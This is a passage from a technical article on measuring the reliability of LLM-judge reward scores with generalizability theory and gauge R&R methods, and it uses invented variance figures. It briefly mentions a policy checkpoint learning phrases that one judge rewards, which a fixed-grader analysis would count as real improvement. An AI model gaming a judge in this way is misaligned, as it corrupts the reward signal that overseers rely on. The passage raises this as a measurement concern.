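With one grader and one call, the universe-score variance is 1.40 and the relative error variance is 0.45, so Eρ² is 0.76. The error variance is 50% larger than in the comparison within a prompt, but the coefficient is higher because the universe-score variance is more than three times as large. The grader is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Prompts contribute 1.00 of the 1.40, so a team that selects the highest scores in the batch would reliably select answers to easy prompts. To find good answers, the team should compare each response with others for the same prompt and use the coefficient of 0.57.

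The team might instead keep every response that scores above 8. This decision uses the score itself, so general leniency counts as error and the absolute error variance is again 0.70. The coefficient Φ is 1.40/2.10 = 0.67. Brennan also takes the square root of the absolute error variance to get the standard error of measurement, which is 0.84 points here. A response with a score of 8 therefore has a 68 percent interval of roughly 7.2 to 8.8 for its universe score. With a more lenient judge, many more responses would score above 8 even if their order barely changed.

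Some pass marks are easier to apply than others. When nearly every response is far above the mark, even a noisy grader makes few mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* includes an index for this situation, Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark. The standard formula adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to the signal:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(τ) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(τ) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

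σ²(τ) is the universe-score variance and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. If the pass mark equals the average, Φ(λ) equals Φ. If the pass mark is one point from the average, Φ(λ) in the running example is 2.40/3.10 = 0.77. A high value may therefore reflect a pass mark far from the average more than a good grader, so a team should use Φ(λ) to compare graders only if the pass mark is the same distance from the average for each.

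### Prompts

Teams often remove prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. The object of measurement is now the prompt, and a prompt's universe score averages over all the rollouts the policy might produce. Differences between rollouts were signal in both earlier decisions, but here they are error:

Universe-score variance = σ²(p)

Relative error variance = σ²(r:p)/nr + σ²(pg)/ng + σ²(rg:p)/(nr·ng) + σ²(e)/(nr·ng·nk)

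With four rollouts, one grader and one call, the error variance is 0.325 and Eρ² is 1.00/1.325 = 0.755. A single response compared across prompts has a coefficient of 0.757. The average of four scores therefore measures a prompt no more reliably than one score measures a response.

This looks wrong because averaging is supposed to make scores more reliable. Brennan examined the same puzzle with students in schools and classes, where many investigators assumed that a test too unreliable for judging individuals would still be reliable enough for judging groups. In his physics course evaluations, with 20 students per class and eight items, the coefficient was 0.65 for classes and 0.83 for individual students. In a science assessment of about 600 California schools, with 20 students per school and five tasks, it was 0.70 for schools and 0.75 for students. Averaging did reduce the error in the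 science scores, from 0.10 to 0.03, but it also removed the differences between students in the same school, which had made up most of the signal.

In the running example, the prompt's coefficient is higher than the single response's only with five or more rollouts. With two rollouts, the prompt also has the larger error variance, 0.50 compared with 0.45 for a single response. Brennan shows that a group mean has a larger error variance than an individual score whenever the coefficient for individuals within a group exceeds (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of individuals averaged. For two rollouts the threshold is 0.5, and the within-prompt coefficient is 0.57.

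Differences between rollouts count as error because the policy produces new rollouts each time it sees a prompt. Brennan generally rejects treating a school's current students as fixed for a similar reason: they are a sample of those who will attend over the years, and one year's class may be unusually strong. Treating rollouts as fixed is more defensible for a stored data set in which the same four answers to each prompt will be used again. This moves σ²(r:p)/nr into the signal and raises the coefficient to 1.10/1.325 = 0.83, but the result then describes the stored answers and not the difficulty of the prompt for the policy.

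A difficulty filter usually applies a fixed cut-off, for example by dropping every prompt whose average reward exceeds 9. General leniency then adds σ²(g)/ng to the error variance, raising it to 0.575, and Φ is 0.63. A team can avoid most of this extra error by dropping a fixed share of prompts, such as the top tenth, as long as the same graders score all of them, because the filter then depends on the order of the prompts, which general leniency does not change.

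### Policies and the single-grader ceiling

To test whether a new checkpoint is better than an old one, a team typically runs both on the same prompts, scores the answers with the same graders and compares the averages. The linear model needs a factor for the policy, labeled c for checkpoint because p already stands for prompts. Policies are crossed with prompts and graders, while rollouts are nested in combinations of policy and prompt.

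The new factor adds four components. σ²(c) is the variance of the policies' universe scores. σ²(cp) is large when policies are good at different prompts, and σ²(cg) is large when graders favour different policies. σ²(cpg) covers graders whose preference between policies changes from prompt to prompt. When we subtract the averages of two policies, the prompt, grader and prompt-by-grader effects cancel, and every effect that involves the policy remains:

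Universe-score variance = σ²(c)

Relative error variance = σ²(cp)/np + σ²(cg)/ng + σ²(cpg)/(np·ng) + σ²(r:cp)/(np·nr) + σ²(rg:cp)/(np·nr·ng) + σ²(e)/(np·nr·ng·nk)

Five of the six error terms have the number of prompts in the denominator. The exception is σ²(cg)/ng. If one judge happens to like the new checkpoint's style, it will give that checkpoint a higher average on 50 prompts and on 50,000. With one grader and unlimited prompts, the other five terms vanish and

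Eρ² → σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(cg)]

This limit is the single-grader ceiling. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives the same limit for benchmarks with a language-model judge and notes that it follows from standard D-study algebra. Anand's model has no separate rollout term, so chance differences between sampled answers are part of the system-by-item component, but they still average out with unlimited items.

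The running example has only one policy, so it can't be used to estimate σ²(cg). A grader's special leniency towards that policy can't be told apart from general leniency, and the G-study counts it in σ²(g). To separate them, the team would have to include several checkpoints. Suppose it does, and finds σ²(c) = 0.04, σ²(cp) = 0.10, σ²(cg) = 0.01 and σ²(cpg) = 0.05 (also invented numbers). The old components for prompts, graders and their interaction shrink to 0.90, 0.24 and 0.10, because part of each belonged to interactions with the policy. The rollout and call components stay the same.

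With four rollouts per prompt and one call per rollout and grader, the results are:

| | 50 prompts, 1 grader | 500 prompts, 1 grader | 50 prompts, 3 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-by-grader error | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| All other relative error | 0.0065 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 |
| Eρ² | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The ceiling is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. Using ten times as many prompts nearly reaches it, but adding two graders at the original 50 prompts exceeds it with less than a third of the grader calls. Small gains near the ceiling require many more prompts. With one grader, it takes 98 prompts to reach 0.75, 514 to reach 0.79 and about 5,200 to reach 0.799. Anand found such counts unstable in practice. For one benchmark, a slight change in the fitted ceiling changed the result from 860 items to no number of items being enough. A team with a target near its estimated ceiling should add a grader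 before relying on such a count.

The ceiling applies to graders that score each answer separately, and its height depends on σ²(cg), the variance that arises when graders favour different policies. If σ²(cg) is tiny, one grader is enough. Crossed studies of language-model judges have found ceilings from below 0.7 to above 0.9, so a team can't know whether one grader is enough without measuring σ²(cg).

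For absolute error, a single-policy study is sufficient. Nothing cancels when the team reports one checkpoint's average as a number in its own right, so the error is the whole variance of that average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects this variance for planned numbers of items, prompt variants and repetitions, and converts it into a 95 percent interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. In the running example, the variance with 50 prompts, four rollouts, one grader and one call is

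σ²(p)/50 + σ²(r:p)/200 + σ²(g) + σ²(pg)/50 + σ²(rg:p)/200 + σ²(e)/200 = 0.277

The interval is the average plus or minus 1.03 points, and nine-tenths of the variance comes from the grader's general leniency. Using three graders with two calls each would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.64 points. With one grader, Φ for comparing policies is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.277) = 0.13, while Eρ² for the same scores is 0.71. The team can therefore compare two checkpoints fairly well if it scored them together, but comparing its new checkpoint with a published average from a different judge would be nearly useless.

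A grader can also consist of several facets. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 writers and two task positions with six encoders, which turn text into numerical features, and four scoring heads, which turn the features into a score. The writer was the object of measurement, so differences between one writer's two essays counted as error, as differences between rollouts do for a policy. Treating encoders and scoring heads as separate facets gives each its own interaction with the writer. A team whose graders combine a judge model with a rubric could split σ²(cg) the same way to find out whether to add models or rubrics.

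### Coefficients and error variances

Eρ² and Φ depend on how much the things being compared vary, as well as on the grader. If σ²(r:p) falls from 0.40 to 0.10 during training while the grader's error stays at 0.30, the within-prompt coefficient drops from 0.57 to 0.25 although the grader is no less consistent. Adding a few very weak policies to a study raises σ²(c) and makes the same judge look more reliable, so a coefficient from one set of policies or prompts does not transfer to another with a different spread.

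For this reason, Brennan (2003) says in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that coefficients almost always need error variances beside them. The error variance is in squared score units, so a team can compare its square root with the score differences the team cares about. But as Brennan pointed out a decade earlier, an error variance alone doesn't show whether the error is large or small relative to the real differences.

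Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference between two policies, which is approximately

1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each policy's average has its own error. In the policy example, the minimum detectable difference is 0.36 points with one grader and 50 prompts, and 0.28 with one grader and unlimited prompts, so adding prompts alone won't be enough for a team that hopes to detect an improvement of 0.2 points. The formula does not use σ²(c), which is hard to estimate because a study includes far fewer policies than scores. In Anand's data, the bootstrap interval for the detectable difference, found by repeatedly simulating the study, extended about 7 percent either side of the estimate. The interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself.

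The name somewhat overstates what the threshold can detect. A true difference of exactly that size would produce an observed difference above the threshold only about half the time, because error is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. For a team to detect an improvement in four comparisons out of five, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.51 points with one grader and 50 prompts.

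### Random and fixed graders

All these results treat the graders as random. If the team regards them as fixed, a rollout's universe score is its average over those particular graders. For two rollouts within a prompt, the formulas become

Universe-score variance = σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p)/ng

Relative error variance = σ²(e)/(ng·nk)

The sum of signal and error variance is the same as before, but some of what counted as error now counts as signal. With one grader and one call, this raises Eρ² from 0.57 to 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. Unlimited calls would now raise it to 1, because only variation between calls counts as error.

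For other objects, an effect becomes signal when it involves the object and otherwise only fixed facets, and it remains error when it involves any random facet. When a team compares responses across prompts, both σ²(pg) and σ²(rg:p) become signal. When it compares prompts, σ²(pg) becomes signal, but σ²(rg:p) remains error because the rollouts are still random. When it compares policies, σ²(cg) becomes signal and the ceiling disappears. The grader's general leniency, σ²(g), drops out of the absolute error but does not become signal, because it is the same for every object.

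| Decision, with one grader and one call | Eρ², grader random | Eρ², grader fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts within a prompt | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Responses across prompts | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Prompts, 4 rollouts each | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Policies, 50 prompts and 4 rollouts each | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Both columns use the same scores, but the higher numbers treat the grader as fixed and so do not support claims about other graders. With a random grader, an Eρ² of 0.71 for policies describes how well the results would hold up on the average of all acceptable graders. With a fixed grader, 0.88 describes how well they would hold up on new prompts and calls with that same grader. A checkpoint that has learned to produce the phrases one judge rewards would count as a real improvement under the fixed analysis, because that analysis defines improvement by that judge's scores.

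Huebner, Skar and Huang face the same choice in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, where two raters marked 419 school texts on eight scales, including vocabulary, spelling and organisation. The scales are fixed if they cover everything that matters about school writing in the pupils' first language. But if the researchers want to describe writing in general, the scales are a sample, because a specialist in second-language learning would have chosen different ones with more emphasis on grammar.

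Reward rubrics often involve both fixed and random facets. A team that defines a good answer as correct, complete and polite can reasonably treat those three criteria as fixed, because replacing politeness with brevity would change what the team is measuring. The judge model that applies the criteria is usually replaceable, so the team should treat it as random.

The choice of which graders count as acceptable affects the result even when all graders are treated as random. Anand calculated ceilings for a panel of nine judges and for the six current models in it, which left out a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Excluding those three raised the ceiling on the benchmark MT-Bench from 0.60 to 0.80. The higher figure is relevant to a team that would use only current models, but it is weak evidence of how the results would hold up after those models are replaced.

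## The same analysis as a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study

A gauge study estimates how much of the variation in an instrument's single measurements comes from the things measured, as the coefficient Φ does for a grader's scores. Engineers estimate the same variance components but report them through different indices, which have pass marks. These pass marks need care with reward scores, because a grader can meet the usual ones and still put nearly a quarter of answer pairs for the same prompt in the wrong order.

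### Parts, operators and trials

Down, Czubak and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement Systems Analysis*, the Automotive Industry Action Group's manual, use an example in which three operators measure each of ten parts in three trials. The model for this standard crossed study is

Measurement = mean + part + operator + part-by-operator + trial

The gauge study has four effects instead of six because it has no factor for prompts. Each answer counts as a separate part, whichever prompt it responds to, so the part variance combines the prompt and rollout components.

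| Gauge study | Reward scores | Components | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Rollout | σ²(p) + σ²(r:p) | 1.40 |
| Operator | Grader | σ²(g) | 0.25 |
| Part-by-operator | Grader's leniency towards particular prompts and rollouts | σ²(pg) + σ²(rg:p) | 0.25 |
| Trial | Repeat call | σ²(e) | 0.20 |

JMP counts the part-by-operator variance as part of reproducibility, which gives:

Repeatability = σ²(e) = 0.20

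Reproducibility = σ²(g) + σ²(pg) + σ²(rg:p) = 0.50

Gauge variance = repeatability + reproducibility = 0.70

The gauge variance is therefore the absolute error variance of one call to one grader. Down and colleagues list the part-by-operator interaction separately, so a team comparing two reports should check whether each includes it in "reproducibility".

Suppose a team gives its 1,200 scores to gauge software and enters the 200 rollouts as unrelated parts. With the mean squares of the running example, the gauge variance is still 0.70. The part variance is 1.385 instead of 1.40, because the rollouts come from only 50 prompts and two answers to the same prompt differ less than two answers to different prompts. This error is trivial, but the software also can't divide the 1.385 into prompt variance and rollout variance. That is more serious because training within a prompt acts only on the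 rollout variance.

Before computers were common, engineers used the average-and-range method, which estimates each standard deviation from the gap between the highest and lowest values. Down and colleagues still include it, but they recommend analysis of variance when a computer is available, partly because the older method can't estimate the part-by-operator interaction. The interaction is close to zero for many mechanical gauges. In the running example it is 0.25, more than a third of the gauge variance, so the average-and-range method would give a gauge variance of only about 0.45.

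### The indices and their limits

Four indices are in common use:

| Index | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent contribution | gauge variance / total variance | 0.70 / 2.10 = 33% |
| Percent study variation | gauge standard deviation / total standard deviation | 0.84 / 1.45 = 58% |
| Precision-to-tolerance ratio | 6 × gauge standard deviation / width of the tolerance | no tolerance |
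| Number of distinct categories | 1.41 × part standard deviation / gauge standard deviation | 1.41 × 1.18 / 0.84 = 2.0 |

The tolerance is the range of values the designer will accept, such as 9.9 to 10.1 millimetres. The 6 in the third formula represents three standard deviations on either side of the average, which covers 99.73 percent of a normal distribution. Older studies used 5.15, which covers 99 percent and gives a smaller ratio for the same gauge.

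Down and colleagues describe the number of distinct categories as the number of non-overlapping 97 percent confidence intervals that span the expected variation of the product. An interval of 2.12 gauge standard deviations either side of a measurement covers about 97 percent of the error, so each interval is 4.24 gauge standard deviations wide. The parts span 6 part standard deviations, and dividing 6 by 4.24 gives the constant, 1.41. With two categories, the scores can do little more than separate high from low.

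In the manual, Down and colleagues give the usual limits. They generally consider a gauge acceptable if its study variation is below 10 percent and unacceptable if it is above 30 percent. In between, the decision depends on the importance of the measurement and the cost of the gauge and of rework. They also want at least five distinct categories. The running example has 58 percent study variation and two distinct categories, so it fails both criteria.

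All of these indices except the precision-to-tolerance ratio are functions of a single number, so each limit corresponds to a value of Φ:

| Study variation | Contribution | Categories | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 14.0 | 0.99 |
| 27% | 7.4% | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 9% | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| 58% | 33% | 2.0 | 0.67 |

These standards are strict compared with those usual in educational testing. A coefficient of 0.90, Stanford AIMS Lab's example target, corresponds to a study variation of 32 percent and would fail the 30 percent limit. The five-category rule is slightly stricter, so a gauge can pass the 30 percent limit and still fail that rule.

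In the manual's own example, analysis of variance gives a study variation of 27.9 percent and 4.9 categories, which Down and colleagues truncate to 4, yet their report still rates the gauge acceptable. For the same 90 measurements, the average-and-range method gives 5.1 categories, which they truncate to 5. Truncation would have a larger effect on the running example, where 1.41 times the ratio is 1.99 and becomes 1, although the exact constant, √2, gives 2.

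For gauges above 30 percent, Down and colleagues suggest averaging several readings of the same part. With reward scores, the readings have to come from different graders. Unlimited calls to one grader would still leave a gauge variance of 0.50 and a study variation of 51 percent. Six graders with one call each would reduce the study variation to 28 percent, and a seventh would raise the number of categories above five.

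### The choice of parts decides the verdict

The part variance depends on which prompts the team puts in the study. Suppose the team adds trivial prompts and nearly impossible ones, so that σ²(p) rises from 1 to 9 while the other components stay the same. The number of categories rises from 2.0 to 5.2, even though the graders are no more consistent.

| | All rollouts, σ²(p) = 1 | All rollouts, σ²(p) = 9 | Rollouts within a prompt |
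|---|---|---|---|
| Part variance | 1.40 | 9.40 | 0.40 |
| Error variance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Contribution | 33% | 7% | 43% |
| Study variation | 58% | 26% | 65% |
| Categories | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column uses the relative error variance because the same graders score every rollout for the prompt. The value in that column is the same whether σ²(p) is 1 or 9. A team that trains on comparisons within a prompt would therefore learn nothing about those comparisons from the grader's passing result.

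Down and colleagues warn that a supplier under pressure to meet a limit may choose parts from outside the normal range of production, or remove real sources of variation from the study. Someone choosing prompts could be tempted to do the same, since adding extreme prompts would increase the part variance and dropping the prompts on which graders disagree would reduce the error.

Engineers disagree about which parts to use. JMP recommends a random sample. Michael Petrovich, in a comment on Wheeler's *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (2011), prefers to choose parts that cover the full range of the instrument, including the region near the specification limits. A reader of Wheeler's *Gauge R&R Methods Compared* (2013) also includes parts that are too small or too large to accept, to check whether the gauge can distinguish good parts from bad.

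A deliberately wide sample is useful for showing how the error changes across the range, but taking the part variance from the same sample is a mistake. Down and colleagues say that if the parts do not represent production, the study's total variation "must be ignored", and they recommend estimating the process variation independently. They obtain the part variance by subtracting the gauge variance from the variance of ordinary production measurements.

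A team can do the same with its training logs, but it has to subtract the right error variance. If one grader scored everything in the log, σ²(g) adds nothing to the spread of the scores. The logged scores would have a variance of about 1.85, and subtracting the full error variance of 0.70 would give 1.15 instead of 1.40. For training within a prompt, the relevant variance is that of rewards around each prompt's average. In the running example, with one grader call per rollout, this is 0.70, and subtracting the relative error variance of 0.30 leaves 0.40.

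### Wheeler's criticism and the case for the limits

Donald Wheeler has objected for decades to how gauge studies express their results. His best-known complaint is that percentages of the total standard deviation are not shares of a whole. In the running example, repeatability is 31 percent of the total standard deviation, reproducibility is 49 percent and the parts are 82 percent, for a total of 161 percent. Down and colleagues warn in capitals that the percentages will not add up to 100.

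This is because variances add and standard deviations do not. *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* gives the example of standard deviations of 3 and 4, which combine to 5. Dividing each by the total gives 60 and 80 percent, but the shares of variance are 36 and 64 percent. A small source of error therefore looks much larger as a share of the standard deviation. In the manual's example, the gauge accounts for 27.9 percent of the standard deviation and 7.8 percent of the variance.

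The limits are harder to justify than the arithmetic. At the 30 percent limit, the parts still account for 91 percent of the variance, and one of Wheeler's readers said he could never understand why such a gauge should be unacceptable, or why 9 percent should pass and 11 percent should not. Limits also vary between authors. SAS's *Average and Range Method* quotes guidelines by Barrentine (1991) that add a boundary at 20 percent.

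Wheeler's alternative sorts measurement systems into four classes by percent contribution, according to SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)*. In the first class, the gauge contributes less than 20 percent of the variance, and the chance of detecting a shift in the process within ten subgroups (small batches of measurements on a control chart) is better than 99 percent. In the second, the gauge contributes less than 50 percent, and the chance is better than 88 percent. The running example, which the manual would call unacceptable, falls well within the second class.

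Unlike the 10 and 30 percent limits, these classes have a rationale, but it was made for monitoring a factory. Detecting a shift over ten batches is more like noticing that a policy has improved than like choosing between two answers. Percent contribution also depends on the choice of parts as much as study variation does. Wheeler acknowledges that a study with ten parts has only nine degrees of freedom for the part variance, so every ratio that uses that variance is uncertain.

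He thinks the same study gives a decent estimate of measurement error. The manual's example suggests that he is too optimistic when operators differ. In that example, the estimated gauge standard deviation is 0.30, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.03. The interval is wide mainly because a sample of three operators gives little information about operators in general. At the upper end of the interval, the study variation would be about 70 percent.

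There is still a reasonable case for using the limits as screening rules. Standard deviations are in the units of the measurement, which makes them easier to picture than variances. A critic of Wheeler points out that engineers in 1962 did these calculations by hand, and that their arithmetic error outweighed any gain from a more refined formula. He adds that the method has helped people solve practical problems, though so have many crude rules. Down and colleagues themselves say that using the limits alone is "NOT an acceptable practice". Their example is a room thermostat, which may have a study variation of up to 30 percent and still keep people comfortable, while a laboratory may need a much better one.

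Screening rules tend to become fixed requirements, though. In another comment on Wheeler's article, Di Michelson reported that semiconductor companies had written a white paper to help their members deal with auditors who insisted on the limits. Wheeler presented most of his criticisms to the Automotive Industry Action Group's members in 1992 and says they gave him an award but changed very little.

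For reward scores, the limits are at best a reason to look more closely at a grader. They rest on experience with manufactured parts, and no comparable experience links a 30 percent study variation to a good or bad training run. The error variance in points is more informative when calculated for the intended comparison.

### Bias, linearity and drift

Down and colleagues list five kinds of measurement error: repeatability, reproducibility, bias, linearity and stability. A gauge study estimates only the first two. Bias is the difference between the average measurement of a part and its reference value, which is the best available estimate of its true value.

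Comparing graders with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, so a bias study needs a reference value. In the manual's example, a laboratory establishes that a part measures 6.00, and an operator then measures it 15 times. The average differs from the reference by less than 0.01, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias runs from −0.11 to 0.12. Because the interval includes zero, the engineer accepts the gauge. A reward team could likewise have a judge score a reference answer 15 times. The reference value should come from a better instrument than the judge, which can be difficult to find. It is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but for a short story the best available reference may be a group of experts who disagree with one another.

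Linearity describes whether a judge's bias changes with the quality of the answer. A judge might score poor answers two points too high and excellent ones correctly. The gap between their scores would then be two points too small, even if the judge were perfectly repeatable. A linearity study needs several reference answers, from poor to excellent, because a change in bias can't be detected with only one.

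Stability, or drift, is a change in bias over time. A gauge study that takes an afternoon can't detect it. If the study lasts longer, taking the measurements in random order prevents drift from affecting some parts more than others, but the drift then inflates the apparent repeatability variation. Down and colleagues recommend measuring the same master part three to five times every day or week and plotting the results on a control chart. Their example uses five measurements per shift over four weeks.

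This is the easiest of the three studies to adapt, because tracking changes requires no reference value. A team can store a fixed set of rollouts and have the judge rescore them every week, which would catch the drift that researchers have measured in some judges. The team should keep the old rollouts even after the policy has changed, since a change in the average score of new rollouts could come from either the policy or the judge.

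### Why rewards rarely have a tolerance

A precision-to-tolerance ratio avoids the dependence on parts because its denominator, the tolerance, comes from the design. For example, a shaft must be thin enough to fit its hole but thick enough not to rattle. Reward scores seldom have such limits, because an answer can't be too good and the zero point and units of a scalar reward model are often arbitrary.

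Using the full width of the scoring scale as the tolerance can be misleading, because a judge may use only part of it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the running example would have a ratio of 6 × 0.84/10, or 50 percent. But if a judge gives nearly everything between 6 and 9, most of that tolerance is unused, and extending the scale with more unused scores would improve the ratio without making the judge more useful. A pass mark is closer to a real specification, because a score on the wrong side of it has a consequence, but a single mark has no width to divide by. The team can instead compare the standard error with the distance of typical scores from the mark, or with the smallest difference in reward that would change a decision.

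### From the whole panel to one decision

All these indices describe a set of graders on average, but a team using a panel may also want to know which individual decisions to distrust. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts ideas from gauge studies to this problem for panels that choose between two answers. Its method, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), gives each majority decision a risk score without using the correct answer.

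The method starts from the probability p that a judge assigns to A. For item i, judge j and condition c, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(j)q(i) + b(j) + δ(c) + κ(jc) + ε(ijc)

The item's effect q(i), which is the panel's shared preference, corresponds to the part, and the judge's general tendency towards A, b(j), corresponds to the operator. Conditions are deliberate changes such as swapping the order of the answers or using a stricter rubric. A change can affect all judges alike, through δ(c), or a specific judge, through κ(jc). Unlike the linear model for reward scores, this model includes a term, a(j), for how strongly each judge responds to the same preference.

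From the fitted model, Ba and colleagues calculate three warning signs. The first is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference. The second rises when a judge's probability conflicts with a prediction based on the other judges, or when the judge is itself uncertain. The third measures how far the probabilities move when the conditions change. The method converts each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1, using a separate set of items without labels, and combines them:

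Risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. In one case from the Chatbot Arena benchmark, every judge chose A when the correct answer was B. The unanimous vote did not indicate an error, but the preference was unusually sensitive to answer order, and the risk score was 0.967.

Across five benchmarks, a wrong decision received a higher risk score than a right one 70.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.3 percent for the best simpler measure of uncertainty. If a team accepted only the less risky half of the decisions, 14.7 percent of those accepted would be wrong instead of 17.4 percent. The improvement was smallest on the two benchmarks without changed conditions. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra calls, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Two of the other three had test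 sets of only 83 and 40 items, so their results are uncertain.

SCUR also did better than the simpler measures on decisions where at least 80 percent of the judges agreed. But q(i) is the panel's consensus and has no independent link to the truth. As Ba and colleagues acknowledge, if all the judges share a bias that persists through every change of order and rubric, the risk score will be low even though the decision is wrong.

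## What is lost when the design is not fully crossed

The running example uses 1,200 grader calls to score 200 rollouts. An ordinary training run would score each of those rollouts once, using 200 calls, and log the scores. A team can calculate the variance between prompts and the variance within prompts from that log, but these overestimate σ²(p) and σ²(r:p) because each also contains variance from the grader. Other designs that use fewer calls mix the components in other ways, and the output doesn't show this mixing.

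Here, a fully crossed design means that every grader scores every rollout more than once. Rollouts are nested in prompts in any design.

### What each component needs

Pairs of scores show which components a design can separate. Two scores tend to be high or low together if they share effects, and their covariance is the sum of the components they share. For example, two graders' scores for the same rollout share ν(p) and ν(r:p), so their covariance is 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40. The full design contains five useful kinds of pair:

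| Two scores with | Shared components | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader, different prompts | σ²(g) | 0.25 |
| Same prompt, different rollouts and graders | σ²(p) | 1.00 |
| Same prompt and grader, different rollouts | σ²(p) + σ²(g) + σ²(pg) | 1.40 |
| Same rollout, different graders | σ²(p) + σ²(r:p) | 1.40 |
| Same rollout and grader, different calls | all except σ²(e) | 1.90 |

The variance of a single score, 2.10, gives the sixth equation needed to solve for the six components. Subtracting the second line from the fourth gives σ²(r:p) = 0.40. The repeat-call component is 2.10 − 1.90 = 0.20, and the rollout-by-grader component is 1.90 − 1.40 − 1.40 + 1.00 = 0.10.

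A design that lacks one kind of pair loses an equation, so at least two variance components can't be estimated separately. Estimating all six separately requires at least two rollouts per prompt, two graders scoring the same rollouts, and two independent calls for each combination of rollout and grader, for a minimum of eight calls per prompt. A cached reply does not count as a second call.

Here is what a team would find, on average, if it applied the usual mean-square calculation to cheaper versions of the running example:

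| Design | "Prompt" | "Rollout" | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 1.00 | 0.40 | g 0.25, pg 0.15, rg:p 0.10, e 0.20 |
| One grader, one call | 1.15 | 0.70 | none |
| One grader, two calls | 1.15 | 0.50 | e 0.20 |
| New grader for each rollout, one call | 1.00 | 1.10 | none |
| New grader for each prompt, one call | 1.40 | 0.70 | none |
| Three graders, one call each | 1.00 | 0.40 | g 0.25, pg 0.15, rg:p and e together 0.30 |
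| One rollout per prompt, three graders, two calls | 1.40 | none | g 0.25, pg and rg:p together 0.25, e 0.20 |

The last design is natural for a team that tests judges on a benchmark with one stored answer per question. It gives the correct coefficient for comparing responses across prompts, 1.40/1.85 = 0.76, because that comparison needs only the merged components. It doesn't show how reliable comparisons within a prompt are, because the 1.40 could come almost entirely from differences between prompts.

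### One grader

In a training log with one grader and one call per rollout, the within-prompt variance is 0.70, made up of 0.40 from rollout quality, 0.10 from the grader's particular leniency towards each rollout, and 0.20 from chance variation between calls. The between-prompt variance, after the usual subtraction, is 1.15, which is 1.00 from the prompts themselves plus 0.15 from the grader's leniency towards particular prompts. For example, a grader that is harsh on geometry makes geometry prompts look harder than they are. The grader's general leniency shifts every score equally, so it does not appear in either estimate.

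A team that treated the 0.70 as real variance between rollouts would overstate that variance by 75%. A larger log would estimate the 0.70 more precisely but wouldn't correct the overstatement.

Many teams also call their judge twice on each rollout. This separates out σ²(e) and lowers the rollout estimate to 0.50, but the estimate still includes σ²(rg:p). The apparent coefficient within a prompt is therefore the fixed-grader value of 0.71 instead of 0.57. The gap widens with more planned calls. With four, the coefficient projected from the one-grader study is 0.91, but the correct value is 0.73.

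A study with one grader treats that grader as fixed, whether or not the team intends it. If the team would accept other graders, 0.71 is only an upper bound, because the same data could come from a grader whose scores reflect only its own idiosyncrasies.

### Graders that change with the rollout or the prompt

Spreading the work over many graders avoids depending on one of them but mixes the variance components differently. If each rollout goes to a new grader from a large pool, the grader's general leniency and its leniency towards the prompt both vary within the prompt. The within-prompt variance rises to 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 1.10, of which little more than a third comes from the rollouts. The estimate of prompt variance is correct, because two rollouts for the same prompt no longer share a grader.

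These figures hold only if the pool of graders is large. With random draws from only three graders, two rollouts for the same prompt would share a grader a third of the time, and the within-prompt variance would average 0.97. Examiners face a similar problem when each student's work goes to a random pair of raters. The simplest analysis treats raters as nested within students, although the same raters also mark other students. DeMars (2015), in *Estimating Variance Components from Sparse Data Matrices in Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, found that the resulting bias tends to be small in large studies.

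If each prompt has its own grader, who scores all four rollouts, the within-prompt variance returns to 0.70, and comparisons within a prompt are as good as with a single grader throughout. Comparisons between prompts are worse, because the prompt estimate is now 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 1.40. A team that drops the prompts that seem easiest would partly be dropping those that happened to get a lenient grader.

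Using three new graders for each prompt, with two calls each, recovers most of the components but still merges σ²(g) and σ²(pg) into a single estimate of 0.40. If the team later has the same graders score everything, their general leniency will cancel when the team compares responses to different prompts, but the team can't tell from this study how much of the 0.40 will cancel. The relative error variance with one grader and one call could be anything from 0.30 to 0.70 (it is actually 0.45). Brennan makes the same point about his writing test, saying that results from a crossed study can predict the error of a nested design but not the reverse.

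A nested design can still be the better choice for collecting the scores that decisions depend on. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, compares two ways of scoring a hypothetical two-essay test. If a different rater marks each essay, the coefficient is 0.73. If one automated scoring engine marks both, it is 0.69, because the engine's leniency towards a particular writer affects both marks and does not average out. The same applies when a team compares two checkpoints on 50 prompts. Using one grader for all the answers gave a coefficient of 0.71. Using a different grader for each prompt, to score both checkpoints' answers, would give 0.86 with the same number of calls, because the graders' preferences between checkpoints average out over 50 graders. Few teams have 50 graders, but rotating a handful over the prompts has some of the same effect.

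### One observation per combination

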